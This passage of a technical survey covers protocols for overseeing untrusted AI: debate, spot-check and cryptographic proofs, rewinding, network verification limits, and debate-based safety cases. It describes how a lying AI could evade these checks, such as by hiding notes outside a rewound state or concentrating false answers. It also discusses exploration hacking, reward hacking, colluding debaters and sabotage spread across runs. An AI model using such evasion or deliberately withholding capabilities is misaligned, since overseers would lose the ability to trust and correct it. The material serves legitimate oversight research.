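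Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without further assumptions. If the best way of breaking up a claim has a sensitivity of ρ at each of d levels, then finding a false subclaim takes at least on the order of ρᵈ queries. Barnes and Christiano had suspected six years earlier that when neither debater can see the flaw, the judge can rely only on arguments whose flaws a random search would find. The proof confirms this for a precisely defined class of protocols. Like all the earlier theory of debate, it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions, so a protocol for more fragile arguments would have to use some knowledge of how people make judgements.

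## Verification with a single untrusted AI

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues objected that debate may be unrealistic because both models need the same abilities and a good reason to argue with each other, and one of them has to be truthful. The last condition worries them most. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when people don't know whether they can trust any AI, yet debate assumes that one of the powerful models is on the judge's side. Both groups designed protocols in which the judge questions only one AI, which may lie freely.

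### Honesty as an assumption and as a strategy

In debate, honesty is meant to be a winning strategy rather than a trait that one of the models must have. If arguing for the correct answer is the best way to win, as in the analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a model that aims only to win will tell the truth whenever its side is correct.

This answers part of the objection. Debate can work without good intentions, but the debater on the correct side must try to win and be good enough at it. Suppose Alice hides an unenforceable clause in a contract. Bob might miss it because Alice is more capable, or he might notice it and keep quiet because he is a copy of the same model and also wants the client to sign. Either way, the judge approves a bad contract. Training should discourage Bob from keeping quiet, since he loses the debate by doing so, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

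With a single AI, the overseer's protection doesn't depend on the AI's goals, because soundness covers every cheating strategy. But this protection extends to fewer tasks. The overseer needs an exact description of the computation, and either the computation has to tolerate some wrong answers or the oracle has to have a special mathematical structure. Some of the protocols also rely on cryptography or on full control of the AI's memory. The AI still has to cooperate, because the overseer gets no answer if the AI refuses to give a proof.

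### Spot-checks on a robust computation

The parity example showed that no single-prover protocol can save the judge many oracle queries on every computation. Chen and colleagues avoid this limit by restricting which computations they accept. A program that consults an oracle is **ε-robust** if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

Suppose a program asks an expert whether each of 10,000 studies is sound, and outputs "yes" if at least half of them are. If 6,000 are sound, reversing the output takes 1,001 changed answers, so the output stays correct even if 10% of the answers are wrong. If the program instead computed the parity of the number of sound studies, a single wrong answer would change the output.

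To get a false result past the judge, an AI has to falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers. Say the program is robust to errors in 5% of them. The AI submits its record of all the answers, and the judge then picks 60 at random and puts those questions to the expert. If the result is false, each check has a chance of more than 5% of hitting a false answer, so the probability that all 60 miss is below

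0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

With 90 checks, it falls below 1%. These figures are the same for a record of 10,000 answers and one of ten million.

The judge must also verify that the AI carried out the rest of the program correctly. This is easy if the judge's computer has time to read the whole record and rerun the mechanical steps, and the 60 checks are then the only human work. Chen and colleagues want to save computer time as well, so that a judge could oversee a computation too long to rerun.

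For this they use an **interactive proof of proximity**, in which a prover shows that a long list satisfies some condition while the verifier reads only a few entries. Because it reads so few, the verifier is guaranteed to catch a list only if it is far from every list that satisfies the condition. Robustness makes this guarantee sufficient, because if the correct output is "no", the true list of answers differs from any list that would produce "yes" in more than a fraction ε of its entries.

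However, the verifier has no trusted copy of the true list, so it has to ask the AI for each entry, which consists of a question and the expert's answer. It can check the answer by asking the expert, but the AI may have changed the question, for instance by replacing a bad study with a good one. If the program's input fixes all the questions in advance, the AI can use an ordinary interactive proof to show that it has the right ones. Arithmetization works here because choosing the questions doesn't involve the oracle.

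### Questions that depend on earlier answers

In many plans, the expert's earlier answers determine the next question. Suppose the expert first decides which of 10,000 studies are relevant, and the program then asks the expert to compare each relevant study with the next one on the list. The verifier needs the answers about relevance to confirm that one of these comparisons belongs in the plan.

The AI could give another proof of proximity for those answers, but this would show only that the comparison follows from some list close to the true one, and there may be many such lists. If study 3 drops out, study 2 is compared with study 4 instead, and if the program groups the studies in twos, every later pairing may shift too. The final result can be robust even when the answers to intermediate questions are not. The AI could therefore wait until the verifier chooses a comparison to check, then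 pick a nearby list that gives the result it wants.

Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the AI send a **checksum** of each stage's questions and answers at the start. A checksum is a short string calculated from a list, chosen so that no two lists close to the true one have the same checksum. For yes-or-no answers, when at most one may be wrong, a simple checksum is the sum of the numbers of the questions answered "yes". If the expert said "yes" only to questions 2 and 5, the checksum is 7. Two lists with at most one error each differ in at most two places, and any such difference changes the sum. Saying "yes" only to questions 3 and 4 also gives 7, but that list differs from the true one in four places. For 10,000 questions, the sum fits into 26 bits.

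The AI can still send the checksum of a slightly false list, but it then has to stick to that list. In each proof of proximity, it must also show that the list matches the checksum. If only a few answers are false, robustness ensures the final result is still correct. The real protocol uses checksums from Reed–Solomon codes, which work the same way but allow more errors. Their length grows with the number of errors they allow.

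The verifier needs one proof of proximity for each stage, so a plan with five stages requires roughly five times as many expert opinions as a plan with one, or somewhat more. Computing time can also be substantial, because one part of it is proportional to εℓD for a program with ℓ oracle queries and depth D (the length of its longest chain of dependent steps). With a million queries and an ε of 5%, εℓD is 50,000 times D. A program that tolerates errors in 5% of the answers also tolerates errors in 0.1% of them, so the verifier can set ε to 0.1% instead. This reduces εℓD to 1,000 times D but requires about 50 times as many expert opinions.

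### Hashes and polynomials

Cryptography can reduce both burdens. In another of their protocols, the AI condenses its whole record into one short string called a Merkle hash. It hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one string is left. The AI sends this string to the verifier and can later reveal any entry along with the intermediate hashes that link it to the string, which number 20 for a record of about a million entries. To change an entry after sending the string, the AI would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for a good hash function.

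The AI next uses Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol to prove that it knows a record that matches the hash and makes the program output "yes". Finally, the verifier chooses 2/ε entries at random and checks them with the expert, which takes 40 questions when ε is 5%. The hash fixes the record for all stages at once, so questions that depend on earlier answers cause no extra difficulty.

A fourth protocol doesn't require robustness, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can query at any point. For example, the oracle might return the square of any number modulo 101, and a program might query it at 3 and then at 5.

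1. The AI writes the questions as a polynomial G, with G(1) = 3 and G(2) = 5. Here G(z) = 2z + 1.
2. It also writes the answers as a polynomial F. If it is honest, F(z) = (2z + 1)², which gives 9 and 25.
3. It commits to both polynomials, and proves that the program outputs "yes" with these questions and answers.
4. The verifier picks a random number for z, asks the AI for G and F at that point, and puts a single question to the oracle.

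Suppose the AI falsely claims that the second answer is 24 and uses F(z) = 15z − 6. If the verifier picks z = 10, the AI must reveal G(10) = 21 and F(10) = 144, which leaves a remainder of 43 when divided by 101. The oracle's answer to 21 is 441, which leaves a remainder of 37, so the verifier rejects. The false polynomial agrees with the true one at only two of the 101 possible values of z. A real protocol uses so many possible values that the AI has practically no chance of escaping detection.

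Only one query is needed, but answering it may take a lot of work. If the oracle is a database extended to a polynomial, a trusted party may have to process every entry to answer the query.

These are the results, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. The number of stages is d, and 2^(−σ) is the chance of accepting a false claim:

| Setting | Can questions depend on earlier answers? | Verifier's oracle queries | Soundness |
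|---|---|---|---|
| Robust computation | No | σ/ε | Statistical |
| Robust computation | Yes | σd/ε | Statistical |
| Robust computation, with hashing | Yes | 1/ε | Computational |
| Low-degree oracle | Yes | 1 | Computational |

Statistical soundness holds against a prover with unlimited computing power, while computational soundness holds only against provers that run in polynomial time. One run of the hashing protocol may accept a false claim with probability up to ½, so the verifier has to repeat the protocol.

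### How safe are the cryptographic assumptions?

If an AI could find two records with the same hash, it could answer each question from whichever record suited it. The low-degree protocol also relies on the difficulty of the short integer solution problem, which concerns grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has proved that either task is hard, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

Guan and colleagues question whether oversight should rest on such assumptions when AI systems are helping to test them. They cite recent AI-generated papers that claim to refute the **Exponential Time Hypothesis** (ETH), a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. ETH holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of "or" conditions with at most three variables each, grows exponentially with the number of variables. The new algorithms would take less than exponential time but more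 than polynomial time, so they wouldn't show that P = NP.

The claims were unconfirmed when news reports of them appeared in late October 2026. OpenAI announced its result on 26 October and said that Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, had verified it. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but still enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two originators of the hypothesis, are leading a review with Ryan Williams of MIT. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that they asked people not to take their involvement as certification.

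Anthropic published a separate refutation a few hours after OpenAI's announcement. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) describes both algorithms as purely theoretical. It also quotes Stefan Szeider of TU Wien, who expects OpenAI's proof to hold but says people must still check that the Lean statement means the same as the paper's claim. Williams said OpenAI had looked into the consequences for encryption and was reasonably sure nothing was broken.

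Even if the refutations hold up, they wouldn't invalidate the theorems of Chen and colleagues, which assume only that no polynomial-time attack exists. But faster attacks that still take more than polynomial time might require longer hashes and larger numbers. Guan and colleagues also cite a paper, likewise unconfirmed, that builds on the claimed refutations to attack elliptic-curve cryptography, but neither of the two cryptographic protocols above uses elliptic curves. The broader worry is still reasonable, because a judge who relies on an unproven assumption is betting that the AI doesn't know an attack that people have missed.

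### Restoring the AI to a saved state

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues replaced the hash with rewinding, which an overseer can do to software but not to a person. In a **rewindable interactive proof**, the verifier saves the AI's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks the next question. The restored state has no record of the earlier question, so the AI's next answer can't depend on it.

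This has the same effect as questioning fresh copies of a debater in cross-examination, but here there is no opponent to choose the questions. Take the four clauses from that discussion, which no assignment satisfies together:

(x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y), (not x or not y)

The verifier picks a clause at random, asks for x, restores the AI to its saved state, and asks for y. The saved state determines both answers before the verifier chooses a clause, even if the AI has never written them down. One of the four clauses must fail, so the verifier finds it a quarter of the time. With a million clauses, only one might fail, and a random choice would almost never find it.

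The AI therefore has to write its record in an error-correcting code. This makes the record longer, but any two different records then differ in a fixed share of positions, so a few random checks can expose a step that breaks the program's rules. They can't expose a false answer from the expert, because a record that contains one can still follow all the rules. The verifier deals with these answers by spot-checking, which again requires the computation to be robust. The protocol goes as follows:

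1. The verifier reads the program once and stores a summary, which it can reuse for every input.
2. The AI runs the program and prepares an encoded record of every step, but doesn't send it.
3. The verifier checks a few positions of the encoded record and restores the AI's state before each question. This tests whether the record follows the program's rules and leads to the claimed output.
4. The verifier picks about 1.8/ε oracle queries at random, recovers the questions and answers from the record with the AI's help, and checks the answers with the oracle.

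If ε is 5%, the last step takes 36 questions, and the probability that they all miss is at most 1/6. The consistency check and the recovery of entries each fail with probability at most 1/12, so the total risk of accepting a false claim is at most 1/3. Running the protocol 26 times reduces that risk to less than one in a trillion.

The theorem covers programs with n input bits, m output bits and S steps (strictly, circuit gates). Apart from logarithmic factors, the verifier's time after the initial reading is proportional to n + m + 1/ε, and the number of oracle queries is proportional to 1/ε. The honest AI's time is proportional to n + m + S, plus a term that grows with 1/ε. The verifier's work therefore barely depends on how long the program runs. Soundness holds even if the AI has unlimited computing power, and the protocol uses no cryptography. However, the theorem assumes that each question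 to the oracle is extremely short compared with the computation, so the verifier cannot ask an expert about a long passage unless the question can refer to it by a number.

Guan and colleagues also show that rewindable proofs can settle the same problems as proofs with several provers who can't communicate. Instead of questioning a second, isolated prover, the verifier can restore a single prover to an earlier state and question it again.

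The guarantee fails if the AI can leave itself notes in storage that the verifier doesn't restore, such as a file outside the saved state. In the example with four clauses, it could then choose y based on the value it had given for x, and so satisfy whichever clause the verifier had picked. A message to another AI or an entry in an online database would also work. Even a clock could help, since it would show how much time the verifier had spent on other questions. An overseer therefore has to control the whole system the AI can reach, which is much easier for a model in a sealed virtual machine than for an agent with internet access.

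### Two tests of the cost

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on the handwritten digits from the 2018 debate experiment. Their oracle was a small network that guesses a digit from six inked pixels. For each of 50 images, a program showed this network many random sets of six pixels and output "yes" if more than half of the network's guesses matched a given digit. The researchers increased the number of oracle queries from 256 (2⁸) to about 67 million (2²⁶) and set the risk of accepting a false result below one in a trillion.

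| Oracle queries in the program | Verifier's queries (median) | Verifier's time compared with running the program | Prover's time compared with running the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 times | 117 times |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The verifier made about 76 queries whatever the program's size, because the program's robustness stayed at about 31%. Verification became faster than running the program once the program made around seven million queries. That point would come much earlier with a slower oracle, since the network's answers were already in a table and looking one up took less than a billionth of a second.

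The test shows that the method's resource use grows as expected, but not that the method helps with oversight. The researchers chose images for which the program was robust, and they point out that the verifier could have found the majority without a prover by asking roughly as many random questions. The prover is needed only if the program does something more complicated with the answers than take a majority. The prover in the test was also a purpose-built program rather than a language model.

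The second test replaced the cryptographic commitments in Flock, a state-of-the-art proof system for checking large batches of hash calculations, with rewinding. This made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. On the largest batch, its time fell from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds. Part of the gain comes from a lower security setting. Flock's prover can privately retry until it gets lucky, whereas a prover under the verifier's control gets one attempt, so a smaller margin of safety is enough. This test involved no oracle. Neither test counts the work of saving and restoring the prover, although each restoration of a large AI model would mean copying its state.

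### Are tasks that people judge robust?

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption for human judgement, because a conclusion that a few human errors could reverse wouldn't mean much. If a task isn't robust, they suggest adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave open which realistic tasks satisfy the assumption.

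Asking several people about each clause protects against mistakes scattered through the record, but it doesn't help verify that a contract of 10,000 clauses contains no unreasonable clause, because a lying AI can put all its false answers in one place. Suppose that only clause 17 is bad, and the program asks 101 people about every clause. To hide clause 17, the AI has to falsify 51 answers instead of one, but those are only 0.005% of the 1,010,000 answers in the record. Catching the lie 95% of the time would take almost 60,000 random checks, whereas asking one person about every clause takes only 10,000 questions.

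The overseer could check a weaker claim, such as that fewer than 5% of the clauses are unreasonable. Spot-checks work well for this if the true share is far from 5%, but a client can lose a lot of money over one clause. In a debate, Bob can point the overseer to clause 17 if he notices the problem. So a capable opponent is most valuable for fragile claims, such as the claim that every clause is reasonable, which a single AI can't prove efficiently.

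Even for robust claims, someone has to know that the margin is wide enough. Chen and colleagues require a program to be robust on every input, which rules out a simple majority vote if any possible set of studies is evenly split. Guan and colleagues require robustness only on the input in question. They could calculate the margin in their digit experiment because they had all the oracle's answers, but a real overseer wouldn't have them. For a majority vote, the overseer can easily solve this by requiring the AI's record to show at least 60% "yes" answers. If the true share is below 50%, more than 10% of the record must be false, and spot-checks will probably reveal this. This requirement stops a dishonest AI from exploiting a close result, although it also stops an honest AI from proving a majority of 55%.

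Honest mistakes can also make the verifier reject a correct result. If an AI mispredicts 1% of the expert's answers, 60 checks will find at least one mistake, and so lead to rejection, about 45% of the time. The overseer could allow a few disagreements but would then need to ask more questions. With 300 checks and up to eight disagreements allowed, this AI would fail less than 0.5% of the time, and an AI with more than 5% false answers would pass less than 4% of the time.

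The best case for these methods is probably a program that reviews thousands of studies in several stages and reaches its conclusion by a wide margin, so that no single study decides the outcome. The overseer can't simply poll a sample of experts, because later questions depend on earlier answers. But the overseer has to supply the program, and Chen and colleagues list tasks that people don't know how to do themselves as an open problem. The AI could propose its own plan and argue for it, as in doubly-efficient debate, but the program would then have to confirm that every step of the argument is correct. One false answer about one bad step would be enough to change the output, so the program wouldn't be robust.

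## Limits on checking a model's behaviour and goals directly

If an overseer could establish once that an AI never gives deliberately harmful advice, she wouldn't need a debate or a proof for every answer. She can also read the AI's program and its weights (the numbers set by training), which nobody can do with a human expert. Several theorems limit what she can learn this way, but most prove less than people sometimes claim.

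### Undecidability and containment

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no algorithm can reliably tell whether an AI will harm people. Suppose that a checker could do this for every program. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program with two instructions:

1. Run T on I, with no access to the outside world.
2. If T stops, do something harmful.

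The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so the checker could be used to solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. A more direct argument uses a program that contains a copy of the checker. The program runs the copy on its own code, then does harm if the verdict is "harmless" and nothing if the verdict is "harmful", so the checker is wrong about it either way.

From Rice's theorem, Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can decide in general whether a program is superintelligent either.

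But these proofs concern a checker that must be right about all programs. An overseer can instead require an AI that comes with a proof of safety. Engineers have used this approach for ordinary software. In 2009, a team proved that the seL4 operating-system kernel, 8,700 lines of C, meets its specification.

The developers of seL4 designed it so that they could prove it correct. The developers of a neural network choose its structure and training data, but its weights come from training, which doesn't ordinarily make the weights easy to reason about. So undecidability doesn't rule out proving that some AI is safe, but seL4 doesn't show that anyone can do this for today's models.

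Undecidability also depends on programs being able to run forever with unlimited memory. A network that reads an input of fixed length and produces one output always finishes after a fixed number of steps, so a checker could in principle try every input. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, so a practical check would need a much faster method.

### Hard questions about small networks

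Many networks consist of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or 0 if the sum is negative. Katz and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether some input makes such a network's output meet a given condition is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in NP.

The proof translates logical formulas into networks. In a simplified version, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and the network adds up two kinds of terms:

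- A clause such as (x or not y or z) becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − (1 − y) − z). If the inputs are 0s and 1s, this is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. It never exceeds 1.
- Each variable x contributes ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), which is its distance from ½. This reaches its maximum of ½ only if x is exactly 0 or 1, so the network gains nothing from in-between values.

For a formula with m clauses and n variables, the network's output is at most m + n/2. It reaches that value exactly when the inputs are 0s and 1s that make every clause true. A fast method for deciding whether the network can reach m + n/2 would therefore also decide quickly whether the formula can be satisfied. The network needs only one layer of m + 2n units.

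A safety claim is usually that no input produces a bad output. This is a coNP-type claim, so some safe networks probably have no short proof of safety, just as some flawless programs probably have no short proof of correctness.

The theorem doesn't show that trained networks are among the hard cases. Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with 300 ReLU units each. Newer verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which has won the field's annual competition several times, can verify properties of some image classifiers with millions of parameters. They calculate a range for each unit's output, and split a unit into "on" and "off" cases only when the ranges are too wide to show whether the property holds.

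This is still far from a general check on a large language model, which may have hundreds of billions of parameters. The claim usually checked for an image classifier is also modest, for example that no tiny change to the pixels of one particular picture changes its label. Nobody knows how to write "gives dishonest legal advice" as a condition on a network's output.

### Does surprising behaviour always have an explanation?

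The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For instance, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman, turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

A reversible circuit turns each string of bits into another of the same length, and never gives two inputs the same output. Let C be a reversible circuit on 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The **computational no-coincidence conjecture** is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

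- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

A random circuit here could have n² layers, each with n randomly chosen and randomly wired gates that act on three bits.

The case n = 20 shows why P would be such a coincidence. About a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If their outputs behaved like random strings, about a million of those outputs would also end in 20 zeros, and the chance that none did would be about 10^(−455,000). There are only about 10^(70,000) circuits of this kind, so we shouldn't expect even one to have property P by chance. Yet some circuits do have it. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has P because it turns the final zeros into ones, which anyone can see from its gates.

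P is a coNP-type claim because it concerns all inputs, and it is as hard as any other claim of that type. Given a formula with n variables, we can build a circuit that acts on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. If x satisfies the formula, the circuit changes nothing. Otherwise, it flips every bit of z. An input whose last block is all zeros keeps those zeros only if x satisfies the formula, so the circuit has P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If V accepted only circuits with P, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP.

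The conjecture is weaker because V may also accept some circuits without P, provided they are rare among random circuits. Neyman gives an example where V probably has to. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. It has about a 37% chance of having P. V has to accept every such circuit that has P, but the unchanged bits may be the only feature it can use to recognise them, so it would also accept those without P. The advice is therefore evidence for P rather than a proof. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* argues that, under an extra assumption, the 99% could be raised arbitrarily close to 100%.

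An earlier version of the conjecture concerned circuits that output 1 on every input. That version was too easy, because V could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1. With P, a circuit might fail on so few inputs that random tests would miss them.

An overseer has the same problem with a model that misbehaves only on extremely rare inputs. A short explanation that a computer could check would give her evidence about inputs that nobody has tried. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use such explanations to estimate the risk of rare disasters and to detect when a model's output looks good for an unusual reason. ARC doesn't require people to understand the explanations.

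Even if the conjecture is true, finding the advice might take too long to be practical. Another limit is that the 99% figure is for random circuits. A model that someone has trained or altered to look safe isn't random, so V could be wrong about such models much more often.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a step towards real networks by asking when a network with random weights behaves like a random function. If it doesn't, a strange pattern in its outputs might not be a coincidence. In a deep network of ordinary ReLU units, different inputs produce increasingly similar outputs. They showed that in very wide networks this similarity fades with depth only if the function each unit applies is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The tanh function qualifies, and so does ReLU after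 subtracting 1/√(2π), or about 0.4.

In the version of the conjecture that Aaronson gives in his talk, the surprising property is that a network with 2n input bits and n outputs never makes all its outputs negative. (The statement in the paper has only n input bits. By the same kind of estimate as before, about 37% of random networks would then have the property by chance, so it wouldn't be surprising.)

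The conjecture is still open in 2026, and there is little evidence about it. Neyman reports that when ARC experimented with small circuits that have P, the reason they had it was obvious on inspection. Aaronson suspects that circuits with such a property would typically have it for an inscrutable reason. Dunbar and Aaronson take no side on the version for neural networks, but they write that a counterexample to ARC's conjecture would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common. Jacob Hilton of ARC says ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if P turned out not to be rare among random circuits, which he thinks is very unlikely. ARC also expects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by chance.

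According to the introduction to the Alignment Forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated the conjecture in 2023 and hadn't worked on it directly for a while, although its research plans partly depend on it. The more recent *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes ARC's focus on estimating a network's average output from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. For one simple type of network with random weights, ARC's method is more efficient than running the network on random inputs.

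Trained networks aren't random, so the method would need advice about their structure, and ARC concedes that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of this. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be written so that no efficient inspection of the finished code reveals how it works, so ARC plans to track structure as it forms during training.

### Agreement on many objectives

Even if an overseer could read a model's goals, people would still have to settle what those goals should be. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication this takes. He treats alignment as agreement among N agents, some human and some AI, about M objectives. Each objective, such as privacy or helpfulness, scores each of D possible situations from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which situation they are in,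 exchange messages, and update their beliefs as ideal reasoners would. They agree if, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that ideal reasoners who start from the same beliefs can't knowingly disagree. In 2005 Aaronson showed that two such reasoners need only about 1/(δε²) messages to agree approximately, however many situations are possible. Nayebi doesn't assume the same initial beliefs, so his protocol must first establish a shared starting point. For one person, one AI and one objective, his upper bound on the number of messages is proportional to D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible situations. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, D is about 10³⁰.

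His general lower bound is that, for some objectives and initial beliefs, any protocol needs at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. The proof in Nayebi (2025), *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, gives each agent a random private number between 0 and ½ and makes the objective the sum of these numbers. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.1, an agent has to send at least 5.5 bits about its number for another agent to agree with it. The proof adds up this minimum over all pairs of agents and all M objectives.

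But adding over pairs counts the same message more than once. With 100 agents, there are 4,950 pairs, which gives about 27,000 bits for one objective. The agents could instead send their rounded numbers to one agent, who adds them up and sends everyone the total. This takes about 13 bits for each number and 19 for each copy of the total, or roughly 3,200 bits. Doubling the number of agents slightly more than doubles the number of bits, whereas the N² in the bound would quadruple it. The argument still seems to support a bound proportional to M · N · log(1/ε), because each agent has to reveal something about its own number for each objective.

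Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should agree on a small set. The general bound supports this only if the number of independent objectives is astronomically large. For one person and one AI with a million such objectives, the lower bound is 5.5 million bits, which is less than a megabyte. Human values probably also overlap, so learning some would reveal a lot about others.

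Nayebi gives a stronger lower bound that also grows with D, but it applies only to agents who change their beliefs gradually and establish a shared starting point in one particular way. For agents with limited computing power, he calculates that his protocol could take more steps than there are atoms in the universe, even with two agents, one objective and very loose standards. This figure is an upper bound for one protocol, so a better protocol might take far less time.

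He also proves that agents who learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling can miss rare events. If their beliefs differ only about something with a probability of one in a billion, they need on the order of a billion samples to notice. He infers that reward hacking (scoring well without doing what people intended) "is globally inevitable". The proof shows that sampling can miss situations where the score is wrong, but it doesn't show that a trained AI would find and exploit them. It does support his advice to concentrate tests on the most dangerous situations instead of spreading them evenly.

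The model assumes that agents don't misreport their beliefs. Nayebi presents this as a best case, since dishonesty can only make agreement harder. But an AI could predict exactly how people would score each situation and still pursue something else, so an overseer couldn't infer the AI's goals even from perfect agreement of this kind.

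## What the proofs assume about judges and training

Debate is meant to make correct answers an AI's best strategy, even when the overseer can't read the AI's goals. But the proofs assume idealised human judges and perfectly trained models, so how far they apply to real oversight depends on how people actually judge and what training produces.

### When most judges make the same mistake

In the proofs, a human judgement is the oracle's answer, so a debate that works perfectly gives the result that people's answers imply, even if those answers are wrong. For example, if most lawyers mistakenly think a clause is enforceable, an honest debater who says it isn't will lose, and the theorem still holds.

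A majority vote removes random errors only if they are independent, and it makes a shared bias worse. If a common misconception leads 60% of lawyers to the wrong answer, the majority of 101 lawyers will be wrong about 98% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues warn that debate and similar methods don't yet have a good way to combine correlated evidence.

Wording can also change people's answers. "Is this treatment acceptable if 90% of patients survive?" and "Is it acceptable if 10% of patients die?" are different questions to an oracle, so the model allows it to answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. The debaters write many of the questions, and a dishonest debater can pick whichever wording helps. The order of speaking may also matter. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

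Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, suggests a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob gets an extra power:

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable. It can mark at most a fraction ε of all questions.
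2. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds despite any set of errors of this size. Bob's rule covers every possible question, so he can't write it down. Irving solves this by saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. The judge asks Cliff whether he rejects a question, and restores him to the saved state each time so that his answers stay consistent. The judge also tests Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many.

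The hard part is deciding what ε is a fraction of. Suppose people commonly face 10,000 questions, all equally often, and ε is 1%. Bob can then mark 100 of them. If Alice's case for caffeine depends on nine trials, he can mark all nine questions about them, and she loses however good her evidence is. A commenter on the proposal made a similar objection. Alternatively, ε could be a fraction of the questions that come up in debates between trained models, which would leave Bob much less room to do this. But a dishonest debater has an incentive to steer towards questions that people get wrong, so it's much harder to believe that people answer 99% of those correctly. Irving points out that the two sets of questions could be very different.

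Another comment asked how anyone could measure ε for questions with no known answers. One reply was that developers could have large teams of experts spend much longer on some questions and compare their answers with the ordinary ones. The other was to raise ε until the method stops being useful and then lower it slightly. That sets ε by what developers can tolerate, which may not be what safety requires.

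### Models that hold back during training

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries. Suppose Bob knows an objection that would expose a flaw in a contract, but he raises it in only one debate in a billion. After a million training debates, he has almost certainly never raised it, so training has never rewarded it. Researchers call it **exploration hacking** when a model avoids good strategies to stop training from reinforcing them. It is hard to notice because the scores level off as they would if the debaters had reached optimal play.

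In 2025 Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI worked out what would have to be true for debate to support a **safety case**, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In their example, an AI agent does research on AI in a datacentre with no outside connection. It works for about 12 hours on something that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The argument goes as follows:

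1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game, so neither could do much better with a different strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low after deployment, because debates continue to judge the agent's work and the developers continue to train it on the results.
4. In this setting, so few errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

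For the first step, the developers need an **exploration guarantee**, which is evidence that the models aren't passing up much higher rewards. Buhl and colleagues think this is a better target than detecting scheming because reward, unlike scheming, is precisely defined. But they say nobody knows how to get such a guarantee yet. One idea is to sample many answers from a model the developers trust and see how much reward the best one earns. Another is to train Bob further while Alice stays fixed, and check whether her reward falls. The second test seems weak on its own, since a Bob who still avoids his best arguments would make Alice look better than she is. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers will also need new methods for looking inside the models.

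The last step depends on how many bad actions a disaster would take. If the agent takes 10,000 actions per run and 0.1% of them are bad, it takes about ten bad actions in an average run. If sabotaging the research takes at least 50, an average run is safe. However, the agent could have the same average if it behaved perfectly in 99 runs and took 1,000 bad actions in the hundredth. Buhl and colleagues reduce this risk by resetting the datacentre, so that separate runs can't easily coordinate. They also have a second model debate the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

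If a single bad action could do great harm, retraining afterwards would be too late. Buhl and colleagues say that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet their low-stakes condition, and that their argument "isn't that strong with current techniques". They still think the argument is useful, because a carefully confined AI could do research on making later systems safe.

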